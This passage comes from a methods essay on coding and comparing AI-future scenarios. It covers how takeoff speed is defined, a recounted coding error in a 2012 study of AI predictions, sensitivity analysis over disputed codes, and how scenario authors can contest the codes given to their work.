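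A definition of takeoff speed based on economic growth can leave a scenario unclassified. In the British scenario Take-Off, automated research causes rapid recursive improvement, and AI outperforms experts at nearly everything from 2029. Yet economic growth only returns to post-war boom levels of a few per cent a year. Christiano's test compares a slower and a faster doubling of world output, and even the slower one requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Neither doubling happens by 2030, so the test cannot yet classify the scenario.

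Which definition to use depends on the purpose of the study, so rereading the scenarios can't settle it. A study of whether governments would have time to respond needs a definition based on clock time, while a study of whether warning signs would appear first might need one that tests for sudden jumps. The researcher should name the definition whenever reporting a gap that depends on it.

### The expert column that wasn't

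A coding error once produced a widely noticed result about AI predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the author gave a range. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34 per cent) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39 per cent). The distributions looked so similar that Armstrong and Sotala called the two groups indistinguishable.

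The published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, concluded that the comparison must have used a label called "expert authority", which described how someone had reached a prediction. 62 predictions had the label and 33 did not, which matched the sizes of the two supposed groups. The label apparently covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own judgment, and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who used a model or an argument would therefore have counted as a non-expert.

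Some people were in both groups, including Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, who each made at least one prediction with the label and one without it, so the comparison was not between experts and non-experts. Repeated names weren't the main problem, though, since they accounted for only a little over a tenth of the data.

Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title as Grace's, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. A misunderstanding about what his codes meant had led to the false conclusion.

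Later groupings by field suggest the predictions did differ. Armstrong supplied the percentages below for Grace's post. The median dates come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which uses an edited version of the data and counts only predictions made since 2000.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
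| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

After the correction, the 2012 comparison no longer shows that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. In the breakdown by field, AGI researchers and futurists expected human-level AI much sooner than other people did. This result is tentative because the median dates for futurists and for others are each based on only six predictions. Grace also didn't have time to repeat the original two-way comparison with people correctly classified.

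The correction doesn't show that experts predict well. AI Impacts points out that groups could differ because some have better information or because optimists choose to work in certain fields. Sotala still considered experts poor at predicting AI timelines, based on other evidence: they disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychological research gave little reason to expect them to be good at it.

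The same data also show that the rules for reading a text can change the result. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries and adding some missing predictions, which reduced the total from 95 to 65. With Armstrong's dates, the median stayed at 2030 after these changes. It moved to 2037 when AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which each author had implied that AI was more likely than not. In AI Impacts' example, Armstrong's midpoint rule could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though their authors probably meant much the same thing.

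### Recalculating under every defensible coding

Grace could find the error because the 2012 data were public. A scenario project should likewise publish each coder's original table beside the final one and define every column precisely.

The next step is a sensitivity analysis, repeating a calculation under different assumptions to see whether the result holds. Sarma and colleagues call for transparent sensitivity analyses of influential models of AI progress. For a scenario table, the researcher would recalculate the gaps with every combination of defensible codes.

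A code is defensible if a coder can support it with a passage and a reasonable reading of the codebook. The trial coding of five narratives had 13 disputed values. If each had one defensible alternative, there would be 2¹³, or 8,192, possible tables. A computer could easily check all of them, and for a larger corpus it could check a random sample.

Only a few of the disputes affect any particular gap. Using the original takeoff definition, three of them determine whether the table contains a fast takeoff with effective rules:

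- whether the takeoff in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is fast
- whether that ending's committee imposes effective rules
- whether the treaty in the race ending counts as effective rules

Three disputes with two answers each give eight combinations. If the treaty counts, the race ending fills the pair in all four combinations. If it doesn't, the slowdown ending fills the pair only when it is coded as both fast and effectively governed, which happens in one of the four. The pair is therefore empty in three of the eight combinations, or 38 per cent of the 8,192 tables.

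| Pair of values | In the trial coding | Share of tables in which it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, effective rules | occupied | 38% |
| Fast takeoff, several actors in power | empty | 75% |
| Fast takeoff, nobody in power | empty | 100% |

The middle pair is filled only if the slowdown ending has a fast takeoff and its Chinese AI counts as a second power. The last pair is empty in every table, but only if a scenario with a missing value doesn't count as filling it. *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves nobody in power and gives no takeoff speed, so it could fit this pair. A researcher should report the result with and without counting such scenarios.

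These shares are not probabilities, because the calculation weights far-fetched and obvious readings equally and treats linked disputes as independent. For example, a coder strict enough to dismiss the committee's decisions as company policy would probably not accept a treaty written by misaligned AIs as effective rules. Removing the two combinations that pair those judgments leaves six, and the share in which the first pair is empty rises from 38 to 50 per cent.

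Random errors need a separate test, because enumerating disputes shows the effect of disagreements between informed readers but not of mistakes, such as a tired coder missing a paragraph. The researcher can change codes at random, at the error rates found in double coding, and count how often each gap remains. A gap that survives both tests is a reasonable candidate for a new scenario. If a gap depends on a single disputed code, it makes sense to reread the text before paying someone to write a new scenario.

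### Letting authors contest their codes

Authors can correct some mistakes that no outside coder could. CFG could say which open-weight combination it meant to exclude, and the British office could say which of its scores is right. Sotala knew how he had coded the data, which helped Grace confirm what had gone wrong.

Authors code their own work less reliably when the code affects how good it looks. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil judged 89 of his 108 predictions (82 per cent) from a 1999 book to be "entirely correct" by the end of 2009. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, an independent check, nine volunteers, each working in a different random order, judged 172 statements from the same book. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes him as an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. The volunteers found slightly more than a tenth of the statements impossible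 to decide, and ambiguous claims like these give authors the most room to judge themselves generously.

Scenario authors have less temptation to be biased when checking a code's polarity than when grading their own predictions, but they may still have something to gain. An author whose scenario dates powerful AI to 2027 could prefer a vaguer code for the timeline once that year has passed, and one who wants credit for originality could argue for a code that puts the scenario in an otherwise empty cell.

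Authors may also remember what they intended instead of what they wrote. Armstrong and Sotala accepted that predictors might disagree with the testable predictions extracted from their work, but did not think this necessarily made the extraction wrong. Likewise, if a scenario does not specify its takeoff speed, the author's private answer is interesting, but it was not available to readers.

Corrections from authors are likely to improve accuracy when they point to a misprint or an overlooked passage, and to add bias when they substitute a later interpretation for what was published. A project can get most of the benefit by sending authors the codes assigned to their scenarios, along with the supporting passages, before showing them the map of gaps. It can accept corrections that cite the published version and record other objections in a separate column.

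Some authors will also be unreachable or uninterested, and those who know the researchers may be more likely to reply. The project should publish the gaps with and without the authors' changes, and list any gap that appears in only one version as disputed.
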